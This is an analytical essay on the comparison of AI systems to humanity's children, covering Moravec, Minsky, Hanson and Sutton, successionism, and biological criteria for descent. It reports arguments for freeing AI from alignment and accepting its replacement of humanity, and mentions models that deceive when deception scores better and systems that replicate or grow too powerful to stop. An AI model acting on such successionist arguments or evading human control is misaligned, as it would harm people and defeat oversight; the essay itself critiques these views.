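# AI as Humanity's Children or Descendants: What the Comparison Assumes About Inherited Values

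## The claim that AI systems are humanity's children

Since the 1970s, some AI researchers and futurists have described advanced AI as humanity's child, offspring or descendant. They expect machines to do nearly everything that people now do, to hold most of the wealth and power, and perhaps to outlast the human species, and they compare this to each generation giving way to the one it raised. At the end of his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as a field, answered the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children."

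Anyone who hears that robots will inherit the earth is likely to picture a conquest. Minsky meant to settle that worry by adding that the robots will be our children. A child who inherits takes nothing by force, and few parents regard what they leave to their children as lost. Earlier in the article, he dismissed the question of whether machines will replace us because he thought it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them".

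A successor is whatever holds humanity's place or power after humanity, with or without a family relation. A descendant is a successor related to its predecessors by descent, though people disagree about which relation counts as descent. Replacement is succession in which the earlier population dies out or loses its place, whether or not the successor is a descendant. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. A person can accept either successionism or the claim that AI is humanity's child without accepting the other.

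### Moravec and Minsky

The comparison owes most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he supposed that machines able to think as well as people would appear within ten years. They would cost less than people to produce and maintain, would live comfortably in space, and could engineer their own improvements. People and machines would work together in the first space settlements, but settlements with more machines per person would grow faster. The human share of the population would therefore fall towards zero, until "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe."

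Moravec thought this less bad than it sounds. He argued that the machine society could take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. Since each of us has to die anyway, and can hope for immortality only through our children and our culture, he thought we should be glad to see the culture grow as capable as possible. Holding it back would, in his view, be close to suicide in the long run, because a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive sooner or later and more competent offspring would cope with it better. The ten-year forecast failed, but the claim about descent does not depend on it.

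A decade later Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, gave the idea its name. Mind children are intelligent machines regarded as the offspring of human minds and culture rather than human bodies. The book bases its argument on how information passes from one generation to the next, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from it, describes the stages. At first DNA was the only carrier. Then nervous systems evolved that could learn, which stored information in the connections between cells and let an animal try new behaviour without growing a new body. What an animal learned died with it until some species could pass on discoveries by example and later by language. Culture then became a carrier too, and people began to keep much of it outside their heads, in libraries and computers. In the last stage, machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and culture passes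 from one machine to another without human biology.

Moravec called this a "genetic takeover". Tyler's *Memetic Takeover* traces the term to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that life on Earth had already changed its genetic material more than once. It credits Moravec with first applying the idea to human culture in 1988. The name may date from then, but the idea was already in his 1978 essay. *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, from the University of Maine, reports a related argument that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood made in BioScience. They argue that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because farming methods and legal codes spread and adapt so much faster. If they are right, people inherit through culture as well as genes, which Moravec's argument depends on. But Waring and Wood are writing about culture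 carried by living people, so their theory leaves open whether a machine that inherits human culture is anyone's descendant.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines of the day to newborns in need of "parental care", but he also foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *After Life*, he called it disappointing to be upstaged by one's progeny and proposed a way to join them, in which a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer and the patient wakes up as a machine. He combines the hope that machines will be our children and live on after we die, as children do after their parents, with the different hope that we will become machines ourselves and not need to die.

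Minsky distinguished between them even less. Most of his article is about living longer by replacing worn parts of the body and then of the brain, which amounts to "making ourselves into machines". The mind-children of his last line therefore include people who have changed piece by piece as well as minds designed from scratch. He saw that the designed minds raise questions ordinary parents have never faced in this form, about what the minds should know, how many there should be, and who decides what they are like, but he didn't answer them.

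### How a current AI system comes about

Moravec and Minsky were writing about machines that nobody had yet built. By the 2020s the comparison could be applied to real systems, and the way engineers make them bears on any claim about inheritance. Most leading systems begin as a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers feed the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn mostly from text that people wrote. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text as some person might have. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many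 answers or actions, a scoring process rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The scores may come from people, from an automatic check such as whether a program runs, or from another AI system. Developers also use existing models to write training examples, grade new models' answers and write software for the next round of development, so a new system takes in material from older systems as well as from people.

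Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend. Value inheritance means passing on what people care about to an AI system. Both require the system to act on values, not just know about them. A model trained on many books about honesty may describe it very well and still give deceptive answers when deception scores better. Alignment also does not guarantee inheritance, because a system might do exactly what one company intends while carrying on very little of what humanity at large cares about.

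### Hanson and Sutton

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, revived Moravec's phrase in August 2023, when public figures were calling for a pause in AI development and warning of human extinction. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, argues that people had begun to fear AIs as they would an alien invasion, even though AIs are "literally our descendants". Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of the person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He holds that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. In his account, people who want AIs to share their world are now giving them tendencies to express and value things like love, laughter, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build better ones will tend to pass these features on. He concludes that AIs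 pass on our genes and are therefore our descendants.

Hanson's argument depends heavily on its opening definition of "gene". A reader who keeps the biologist's meaning can accept every later step and conclude only that AIs will resemble us in some respects. The later steps are still fairly bold factual claims: that training instils love and liberty, and that these survive when one AI builds another. Having argued that AIs are our descendants, Hanson makes an evolutionary case for siding with one's descendants, however strange. He says that those who would permit only aligned AI want it "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled", and he argues that we should free our artificial descendants to choose what they become.

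Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He spoke on succession to AI in Shanghai in July 2023 and laid out the argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He argues that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run, and that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. He also expects them to go beyond the human level to superintelligence, and the most intelligent things around to gain resources and power over time. Together, Sutton says, these make succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable.

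Patel accepted all four steps, but they are open to doubt, starting with the first. Governments can restrain a particular technology without sharing a view on how to run the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had no such shared view in 1963 and still signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Hanson's Quillette essay inadvertently supports this point when it opens by complaining that fearful societies have "greatly restrained" nuclear energy and genetic engineering, since those societies were no more united than Sutton allows. Greater intelligence also doesn't necessarily lead to power. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, imagined an Earth on which robots far cleverer than people do all the work, pay taxes that fund a long human retirement, and have no vote. He expected few qualms about "keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised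 bondage", since designers could build them to enjoy it. The machines would go their own way only beyond Earth, where they would be free of human customers and human law. He may have been too hopeful about how long that arrangement would last, but anyone who argues that intelligence leads to power has to show why it would fail.

Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion is narrower than the word "succession" suggests. It covers augmented humans as well as AI, so it does not entail replacement, and Sutton himself says that the outcomes could be good or bad. Inevitability also gives no one a reason to be pleased, so he offers separate reasons for that. He sees succession as a great success for the long human effort to understand the mind, and as a transition in the history of the universe from things that replicate to things that somebody designs. He also appeals to kinship. He told Patel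 "It's our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found it curious that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Sutton's view is very different from Hanson's. If AIs are literally our descendants, as Hanson holds, anyone who denies it is mistaken. Sutton treats kinship as a choice, so he can recommend it as the more cheerful option but can't say that someone who declines it is wrong. Minsky is closer to Sutton, since he says he much prefers the "mind-children" attitude. Patel's reply to Sutton applies whether kinship is a fact or a choice. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even if they were kin.

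### The argument in five claims

None of these authors sets out the comparison as a list of premises, and no two of them use quite the same ones. Assembled from their writings and put as strongly as they allow, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI systems descend from humanity, because culture as well as genes carries inheritance from one generation to the next, and AI systems come out of human culture.
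2. They inherit human values, because people make them from the record of human life and train them to act on what people care about.
3. Human descendants would change as much anyway. Given enough time or enough technology, our biological great-grandchildren would also have values that we should find alien, so a difference in values is no special objection to AI.
4. Descent is a reason to favour one's descendants, or at least to release them to live as they choose, and the reason holds for artificial descendants too.
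5. It is therefore no great harm if AI displaces humanity, or no greater harm than when one generation dies and another takes over.

Moravec relies most heavily on descent and states its conclusion most openly. He also makes some use of value inheritance. The machine society he described in 1978 takes our treasures with it because doing so is in its own interest, and the spacefaring minds he described in 1994 keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, which he called both the DNA and the moral code of the world after biology. His support for release is qualified, as the disenfranchised robots show, but he opposes any attempt to stunt the growth of the culture as a whole. His version of the fourth claim rests on fitness and hardly at all on affection. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he said that evolution shaped people for villages of a couple of hundred relatives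 and friends, but we now live among millions of strangers, so we might build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

Minsky relies on descent and the conclusion, and says little to connect them. He says that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to see that their struggle does not end in "meaningless waste". Hanson relies on strong forms of descent, value inheritance and release. He says little about equal drift in the Quillette essay, but he argues for it in other writings, where he treats much of the fear of AI as fear of the future in general.

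Unlike the others, Sutton hardly relies on value inheritance. When Patel suggested giving AI robust, prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. He also expects language models to give way to systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. If that happens, human text, the most obvious way human culture now gets into AI systems, would matter much less. Sutton relies on the third claim instead of the second. He told Patel that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

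The second and third claims are in tension. The second is reassuring because it implies that AIs will be like us, and the third because it implies that it would not matter much if they were not. An advocate may hold both, with the third as a fallback, but evidence for one tends to make the other less necessary. Someone who moves from the second to the third when the evidence on training looks poor has changed the argument. The third claim also needs a comparison of rates. Human values drift over centuries, but this does not show that they drift as far, or in the same directions, as the values of systems that other systems design within a few years.

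*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an early critical essay in The New Atlantis, challenges the link between descent and shared values. It calls Moravec and his allies "extinctionists" and objects to their use of "we", as when the inventor Ray Kurzweil says that "we will be software". If the machine world is as different as its admirers promise, the essay argues, it would be a radical break, and we would have no reason to expect human traits such as love, curiosity or compassion to survive it. The large-eyed lemur that was our distant ancestor would be terrified in our world, and we would fare no better in the world of the machines. The example is a good one, but Hanson could also use it, because we really are the lemur's descendants even though we lead lives it could not have wanted or understood.

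### Successionists today

For a long time only a few professors held these opinions, but they now have a following in the AI industry. Sigal Samuel described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we should want it to replace humanity. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that advise the US government.

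Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe and has become highly influential. One evening with a self-selected group cannot show how common it is, and those present did not all agree. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve the human species and keep a version of it going. But Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has also found similar sentiments to be common among AI researchers in general. In remarks excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he describes repeatedly hearing at gatherings of AI researchers that parenthood makes people too attached to their own species. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that David A. Price, in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, called people who hold such sentiments "cheerful apocalyptics".

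That opinion would be a strange one for Moravec or Hanson to hold, and it divides successionists. Faggella's argument doesn't depend on AI being humanity's child. He describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that happens to carry it, and argues that if AI could carry the flame further and fill the universe with better experiences, we should let it. By this reasoning, an AI that arose on another planet would do just as well. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement known as effective accelerationism in 2022, likewise professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and puts his faith in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Page was criticising Musk for giving weight to membership of a group, and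 a parent who prefers their own child does something similar.

An advocate who argues from worth alone has to say what makes a successor worthy and how anyone could tell. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* takes this approach without joining the successionists. It asks whether the AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care for art and science beyond their usefulness. An AI could be our descendant in any sense and still fail all of these tests, or pass them and owe us nothing. Older writers did not separate the argument from worth from the argument from descent. Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 paper, three years after he called such machines our "mind children".

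The family wording is still ambiguous, since the "children" can be uploaded human minds or AI systems trained on human text. Spinney (2026), in the Guardian article *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, begins at a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host congratulated guests from the AI industry on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their own minds instead. *After Life* expresses the same hope, that one can escape the parent's fate by becoming the child. A researcher from a major AI company, who sat next to Samuel after the New York symposium, thought it acceptable if no humans survived in any form. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because developers had trained the AIs on human text.

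## What would make an AI successor a descendant

Hanson holds that AIs are literally our descendants. Sutton thinks we may call them our offspring if we like, and Moravec wrote in 1978 that the machines would descend from our culture but not our genes. Each has a different relation in mind, and a conclusion that follows from one may not follow from another.

At least five relations might count as descent. The loosest is making, in which a thing descends from whoever caused it to exist. Copying with variation is stricter. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, so ideas or machines might meet them. The third relation is material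 overlap, in which some physical part of the parent becomes part of the offspring, as an egg cell does. The fourth is gradual transformation, in which the successors are the earlier beings themselves after many small changes. The fifth is recognition, in which our descendants are whatever we choose to count as ours.

The cases in the table show that one of these relations can hold without the others. For the two children, "us" means the parents who raise them, since an adopted child is as human as any other. In the remaining rows, it means humanity.

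| Case | Made by us | Copied from us, with variation | Shares matter with us | Same beings, changed | Counted as ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological child | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a new person | Nearly always |
| Adopted child | No | In culture, not in genes | No | No | Yes |
| Bridge | Yes | No | No | No | Possible, but nobody does |
| Uploaded human mind | Yes | Yes, very closely | No | Disputed | If we choose |
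| AI trained on human text | Yes | In part | No | No | If we choose |
| AI trained only on its own experience | Yes | Hardly at all | No | No | If we choose |
| Alien civilisation that learned from our broadcasts | No | In part | No | No | If we choose |

### Making and copying

If being made by people were enough to make AI our descendant, a bridge would be a descendant of its engineers. Nobody thinks bridges should be free to choose what they become, so saying only that people made AI doesn't yet give a reason to treat it differently from a bridge. A broader idea of lineage doesn't help, because it also includes bridges. Noema's *AI Is Life* argues that cells, dogs, trees and computers all need evolution and selection along a lineage before they can exist. Bridges likewise depend on steel, arithmetic and several thousand years of earlier bridges.

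In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives three conditions for reproduction: it produces a new individual, some specific existing individuals are mainly responsible for producing it, and those parents are of the same kind as the offspring, "broadly understood". He uses these conditions to separate reproduction from growth, from the appearance of individuals with no definite parents, and from the production of waste and artefacts. The bridge fails the third condition because engineers and bridges are not of the same kind.

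Godfrey-Smith adds that the conditions could apply to nonbiological things, so being a machine does not rule out an AI system. The requirement of specific parents is harder for it to meet. A huge number of people wrote the text used to train a large language model, and most of them did not know they were contributing to one. The engineers who trained it wrote very little of that text. An advocate can reply that the parent is humanity as a whole, or its culture. That reply is coherent, but it leaves AI without the particular parents that every human child has.

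Hanson's essay in Quillette relies on copying, and its broad use of the word "gene" has precedents in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022) traces the idea to the biologist George Williams. In 1966 Williams defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as any hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes by itself. Richard Dawkins later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Neither definition requires DNA, but Williams's includes a test that Hanson leaves out, under which a belief or custom that changes faster than selection can act on it is not a gene, even if it shapes behaviour. By that test, love and liberty count as genes only if they survive fairly intact when one AI builds another.

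Suppose that a civilisation forty light years away has been receiving our radio and television for decades, and has copied our music, some of our law and our ideas about romantic love. By Hanson's definition, these aliens carry some of our genes and are to that extent our descendants. His criterion therefore does not distinguish descendants from aliens, although the main point of his essay is that AIs are our descendants and not "co-existing competing aliens".

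He could answer that descent comes in degrees. The aliens had a culture before they heard from us, whereas a language model gets nearly all of its culture from people. This seems to me the right answer, but if descent depends on the share of culture that comes from us, an AI trained only on its own experience is barely a descendant, as is any later system whose makers have replaced most of the human material.

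Another way to exclude the aliens is to be stricter about copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as it stood in 2014, describes a proposal by Kim Sterelny and two colleagues that one thing is a copy of another only if it comes from a process whose function is to make the new thing like the old one in the relevant respects. Teaching a child to speak has that function, but broadcasting a soap opera that aliens happen to pick up does not. Most of the people whose words went into pretraining were writing for one another, and engineers collected the text later, so in this respect pretraining is more like the aliens' case than the child's. Post-training is closer to teaching, because developers use it to pass on particular ways of behaving.

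A more basic difficulty is that passing culture to someone does not make them your descendant. When one person learns a tune from another, the learner's copy of the tune descends from the teacher's, but the learner does not descend from the teacher. Copying culture gives us a family tree of tunes, recipes and legal codes. Moravec kept to this distinction in 1978, when he called the machine society a descendant of our culture. Hanson moves from "AIs will pass on your genes" to "and are your descendants". That step works for DNA because DNA normally reaches a new body only through reproduction. Culture can spread without reproduction, so a reader persuaded by Hanson's essay carries some of Hanson's genes, in his sense of the word, without being his child.

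An advocate might do best to define a descendant as something that we both made and copied from ourselves. This excludes the bridge, which nobody copied from its builders, and the aliens, whom we did not make. It includes biological children, uploads and language models, but also portraits. To exclude portraits, the advocate can add that descendants must be able to produce further copies, as Lewontin's conditions suggest. An AI that helps to build its successors might meet this requirement. The resulting definition is respectable, but much narrower than the claim that AI as such is humanity's child, because it leaves out the systems that Sutton expects to win, which learn from experience instead of from people.

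### Whether matter has to pass on

For some biologists and philosophers, copying is the wrong place to start. James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, argues that offspring are not just things that resemble their parents. The parents make them out of parts of themselves. The 2014 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out a version of this view in steps, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry based on Griesemer's work:

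1. One individual begets another if it is at least part of the efficient cause of the other, that is, of what brings it about.
2. They overlap materially if something that is a physical part of one at one time is a physical part of the other at another time.
3. An individual progenerates another if it both begets and materially overlaps it.
4. Reproduction is progeneration that increases the number of distinct objects of a given kind.
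5. A reproducer is a product of progeneration that can develop the capacity to progenerate in its turn.

The third step requires both causation and material overlap. A kidney recipient contains part of the donor, but the donor did not bring the recipient into existence. People build bridges, but a bridge contains no part of its builders. The fifth step adds development, since most organisms have to develop before they can reproduce.

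The criterion requires material overlap between each generation and the next, but the same material does not have to last through the whole lineage. When a DNA molecule replicates, each new molecule gets half of the original material. After *n* rounds the average share of original material in each copy is 1/2ⁿ, which after twenty rounds is about one part in a million. A remote descendant may well contain nothing that was ever in the ancestor. AI systems do not meet the criterion because there is no material overlap between people and even the first AI systems.

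Godfrey-Smith thinks that material overlap between parent and offspring is common but that a general theory of evolution should not require it. His best counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV. A retrovirus causes an infected cell to copy the viral RNA into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes the sequence back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of a new particle was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses have clear parents, pass on small variations and evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction because the parent determines the offspring's form but supplies none of its matter.

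Griesemer took up the challenge in a conference paper. The encyclopedia reports his reply that Godfrey-Smith read too much into the requirement, which mainly expressed the idea that parents cause their progeny. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, defends an account in which heredity and development are entwined. *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2022) still treats reproduction as a material process, but extends the account to "hybrid" reproducers whose development has outside scaffolding. If the requirement is as weak as the reply suggests, it gives little reason to exclude AI. I think the retrovirus example is decisive in any case, so anyone who denies that AI descends from us needs a better reason than that no human tissue goes into it.

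Formal reproduction still has limits, and prions, Godfrey-Smith's least convincing case, show one of them. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins with the same amino acid sequence to take on its shape. It does not create those proteins or determine their sequence. He finds it very doubtful that this is reproduction, because the "parent" seems to reshape something that already existed. The aliens who watch our television are like the refolded protein. An adopted child is too, as far as upbringing goes, because the child exists before the adoptive parents have any influence. A language model is closer to the retrovirus, because the network is mostly random numbers before pretraining and there is no earlier mind for human text to reshape.

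An advocate might also appeal to ferns. The leafy plant sheds spores, and a spore grows into a small, flat, often heart-shaped organism that usually feeds itself and looks nothing like the leafy plant. Its eggs and sperm then produce a leafy plant again. Godfrey-Smith concludes that parents and offspring need not be particularly similar, so AI's strangeness does not rule it out as our offspring. But the fern returns to its leafy form every second generation, while nobody who calls AI our child expects AI to produce humans in turn.

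### Transformed humans and machines built afresh

Discussions of succession often confuse two kinds of successor that the criteria separate. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) writes that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans who would be transformed versions of ourselves, through radical enhancement or uploading. AI successionists want developers to build autonomous superintelligences from scratch, beings that we create but that are "not otherwise evolutionarily related to us". Torres, a philosopher who opposes both plans, compares these machines to an invasive species let loose on an island. Torres also complains that journalists who write only about AI successionism miss the people who reject it but still want something other than our species to run the world. Torres's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has talked of merging with machines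 and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading.

The comparison with an invasive species works well for displacement, because rats can displace an island's birds without malice. It works less well for origins, because the rats learned nothing from the birds, whereas a language model learned most of what it knows from us. It would fit an AI trained only on its own experience much better. Torres says that the machines are unrelated to us, and so assumes that culture does not make relatives. Hanson assumes that it does, though the question matters less to those who are displaced than to philosophers.

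Torres's distinction also depends on whether an upload is a transformed human. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) argues that an upload would not be the person whose mind was uploaded. A computer can run two copies of an uploaded mind. If both were you and one died, you would be both alive and dead; if one were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once. Torres concludes that nobody can duplicate a self, so uploading a mind does not upload a self. Torres also cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who describes uploading as an expensive form of suicide.

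A defender of uploading can say that the problem arises only when someone makes a second copy, and that an upload might still be you if there is only one. I'm not sure who is right. But if Torres is right, an upload fails as a continuation of the same person and for that very reason looks more like offspring, since a parent can have one child in France and another in China without contradiction. Moravec wanted both a child to live on after us and a way of living on ourselves, and the duplication argument suggests that uploading offers at most the child.

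Gradual transformation has a similar oddity in the table, where the ordinary biological child fails it. A daughter is not a gradually altered version of her mother, although the line they both belong to changes gradually. If the criterion means that an individual survives through gradual change, it is not about descent at all. If it means that a line continues, it needs copying or material overlap to explain what connects the members of that line.

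Some possible successors fall between Torres's two kinds. Minsky's people replace their brains part by part, and the parts might themselves be trained AI systems. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) imagines a society that gives each child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents used, including what those systems had learned from the parents. Human and AI would then pass from parent to child as a pair, and pairs that did better would leave more pairs like themselves. Such a lineage would plainly descend from us, although more and more of what it passed on might come from the AI.

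### Sutton on design and on choice

Sutton made two remarks to Patel that fit poorly with the idea of AI as offspring. He described the arrival of AI as one of four great stages of the universe, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed entities. He called people, animals and plants replicators, meaning that we can make more of them without really understanding how they work, and said that with AI we enter an age of design. Future AIs "may not be replicated at all", he said, because AIs will design other AIs and everything will be designed and constructed.

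If that is right, the change Sutton welcomes is the end of descent as biologists understand it. Parents don't design their children; they pass something on, and mostly find out later what it was. Sutton introduces the age of design by pointing out that people already design their buildings and technology, which makes AI the latest in a series of designed things that includes bridges. For him, AI differs from the rest because it can design things itself. That is a good reason to think AI is important, but it doesn't show that AI is kin, because someone could build an excellent designer without copying anything from people.

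Sutton may be wrong about the change, though, which would partly rescue the comparison. By his own test, today's leading systems belong with the replicators. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior, and nobody fully understands the result. Copying the model is nevertheless easy. In that respect, a language model is more like a child than a bridge. Sutton would say that language models are a dead end and that he means later systems. In that case, the comparison fits language models better than the successors he has in mind.

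His other awkward remark is that calling AIs our offspring is "our choice". This is the recognition criterion, and adoption shows that it can be a serious one. An adopted child is a full member of the family without being the parents' biological child. But adoptive parents take on duties that a court can enforce, and over years of living together the child normally comes to regard them as parents too. Someone who merely decides to think of AI systems as offspring and feel proud of them takes on no duty and doesn't change the systems.

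It is also unclear who would decide whether AIs belong to the family. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable starts from the premise that humanity has no unified point of view. If so, there is no "we" to make that decision, and some people will say yes and others no.

Choosing to regard machines as humanity's children can't settle how much harm is done if humans die out and machines carry on. Suppose two people foresee this future and only one of them makes that choice. If the choice settled the harm, the same deaths would be an ordinary change of generations given one person's choice and a catastrophe given the other's, and a person could reduce the harm by changing their mind. The choice might make a small difference, because a person who sincerely sees the machines as heirs may die with fewer disappointed hopes. But it doesn't change how many people die or what they would have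 done with the rest of their lives. Any good reasons for the choice, such as that the machines care about what we care about, can support a conclusion about harm directly, and the choice adds nothing to them.

Writers on extinction have mostly tried to keep such choices out of their definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a strict biological definition, under which humans are extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, whatever we decide about the status of machines. The wider notion of humanity is less settled. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. They leave the question open because most of the safety work they have in mind would be the same either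 way.

### The missing definition

If developers use AI systems to build other AI systems, checking that the first one is safe is not enough. Andrew Critch and David Krueger therefore propose, informally, that a system B is a descendant of a system A if A takes actions that create B, and that descendants of descendants count as well. They interpret "create" broadly, so A may create B by its own planning, as a tool used by a person or another system, or by accident. They extend the idea to people too, so when an institution builds an AI system, one can view the system as the institution's descendant.

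This is the making criterion again, which counts anything we make as a descendant. Its looseness is an advantage for safety engineers, because counting too many things only wastes some effort on checking them. It is a problem for advocates who think we should favour our descendants, because they would have obligations to everything we make, including bridges.

Critch and Krueger wrote that there was no characterisation of "instantiating descendants" that was both rigorous and applicable to the real world. Some formal work had dealt with agents that copy or "teleport" themselves, but most theoretical models put a sharp boundary between a system and its environment, with inputs through fixed sensors and outputs through fixed actuators. Real systems are part of the world they act on, so the boundary is less clear. Critch and Krueger also did not think it safe to rely on people to identify descendants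 without a definition, since a capable system might replicate or engineer new systems in ways that people would not recognise.

An example originally used to discuss responsibility shows how hard it is to decide what an AI system descends from. Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one crucial ability. Group B publishes an algorithm for its own purposes, and Group A's system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. One could call the result a descendant of A's system, of B's algorithm or of both groups, or just the same system after it had learned something. Biologists have the same trouble with aspens, because what look like thousands of trees may be a single plant with a shared root system. They have argued for decades over when a plant has reproduced and when it has merely grown.

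Rainey returned to the problem in 2026 from a biological perspective. His test is whether there is a parent-offspring relation through which variation, heredity and differential reproduction can operate. He finds that present AI systems fail this test. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over from one version to the next, but he describes this as "persistence without descent", closer to the inheritance of acquired characteristics than to Darwinian evolution. He contrasts this with possible future AI lineages that would replicate and vary on their own. He concedes that even then, the blurred line between evolution and design would raise questions about what counts as reproduction.

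His verdict on present systems is arguably too strict. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train a copy further and release the result. The new model starts from its parent's published weights and ends up somewhat different, and popular models leave many more offspring than unpopular ones. People do the copying, but retroviruses also depend on cells to copy them. Even so, this is AI descending from AI, much as bridges descend from earlier bridges. Accepting that machines have family trees does not require putting a human being at the root.

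### Descent and shared values

None of the five relations guarantees that successors will care about what we care about. Making something implies nothing about its values, and recognizing it as a descendant only reflects our attitude toward it. Gradual transformation keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total change. Copying gives some reason to expect resemblance, but only in what is copied. A model trained to predict text primarily copies how people write, and whether it also copies what they value depends on the details of training.

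Critch and Krueger's definition of a heritable purpose separates being a descendant from sharing an ancestor's purpose. A system has a heritable purpose if its own actions serve that purpose and the actions of its descendants, taken together, serve it too. Their analogy is a company whose subsidiaries all work for the parent's original aim. A subsidiary that turns against that aim is still a subsidiary. Similarly, if an AI system that people had built caused human extinction, Critch and Krueger would say that the survival of the human species was not a heritable purpose of human civilisation, but they could still call the system a descendant.

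Transmissible cancers, which Rainey discusses, are a biological example of hostile descendants. They occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. Each began in the cells of one animal, escaped that animal's controls on cell growth, and has since spread from body to body as an independent lineage, evolving by natural selection. The animal's body made the first cancerous cells, which were altered copies of its own cells and physically part of it, and healthy tissue presumably became cancerous gradually. These cancers meet every criterion in the table except recognition, yet they live at the expense of the kind of animal they came from. The example shows that very close descent is compatible with a complete conflict of interests, though it can't show what a thinking descendant would want, because tumours have no values.

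Rainey reaches a similar conclusion about AI, in an analysis he calls speculative. If people and AI systems became so entangled that natural selection acted on the combination, he writes, the fact that AI came from us "would confer no protection". He cites the origin of complex cells, when two microbes joined and one became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes and is regulated by the nucleus. Nothing in evolutionary theory implies that the partner that started the arrangement will control it.

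People often feel loyalty to their parents, teachers and country, and a descendant might be loyal to us even if it shared few of our other values. Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers investigate whether an AI system could derive acceptable behaviour towards humans from a principle of loyalty or reciprocity to those who allowed it to exist. They expect researchers would first have to debate at some length how to define loyalty to humanity in technical terms, and then work out how to make a system learn it.

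## How human values pass into AI systems and from one system to the next

Hanson argues for value inheritance in a few sentences of his Quillette essay. He predicts that love, laughter, law, liberty and other things people value will pass from people to machines, and then from machine to machine. Experiments can test both predictions, but they can't settle the question of kinship.

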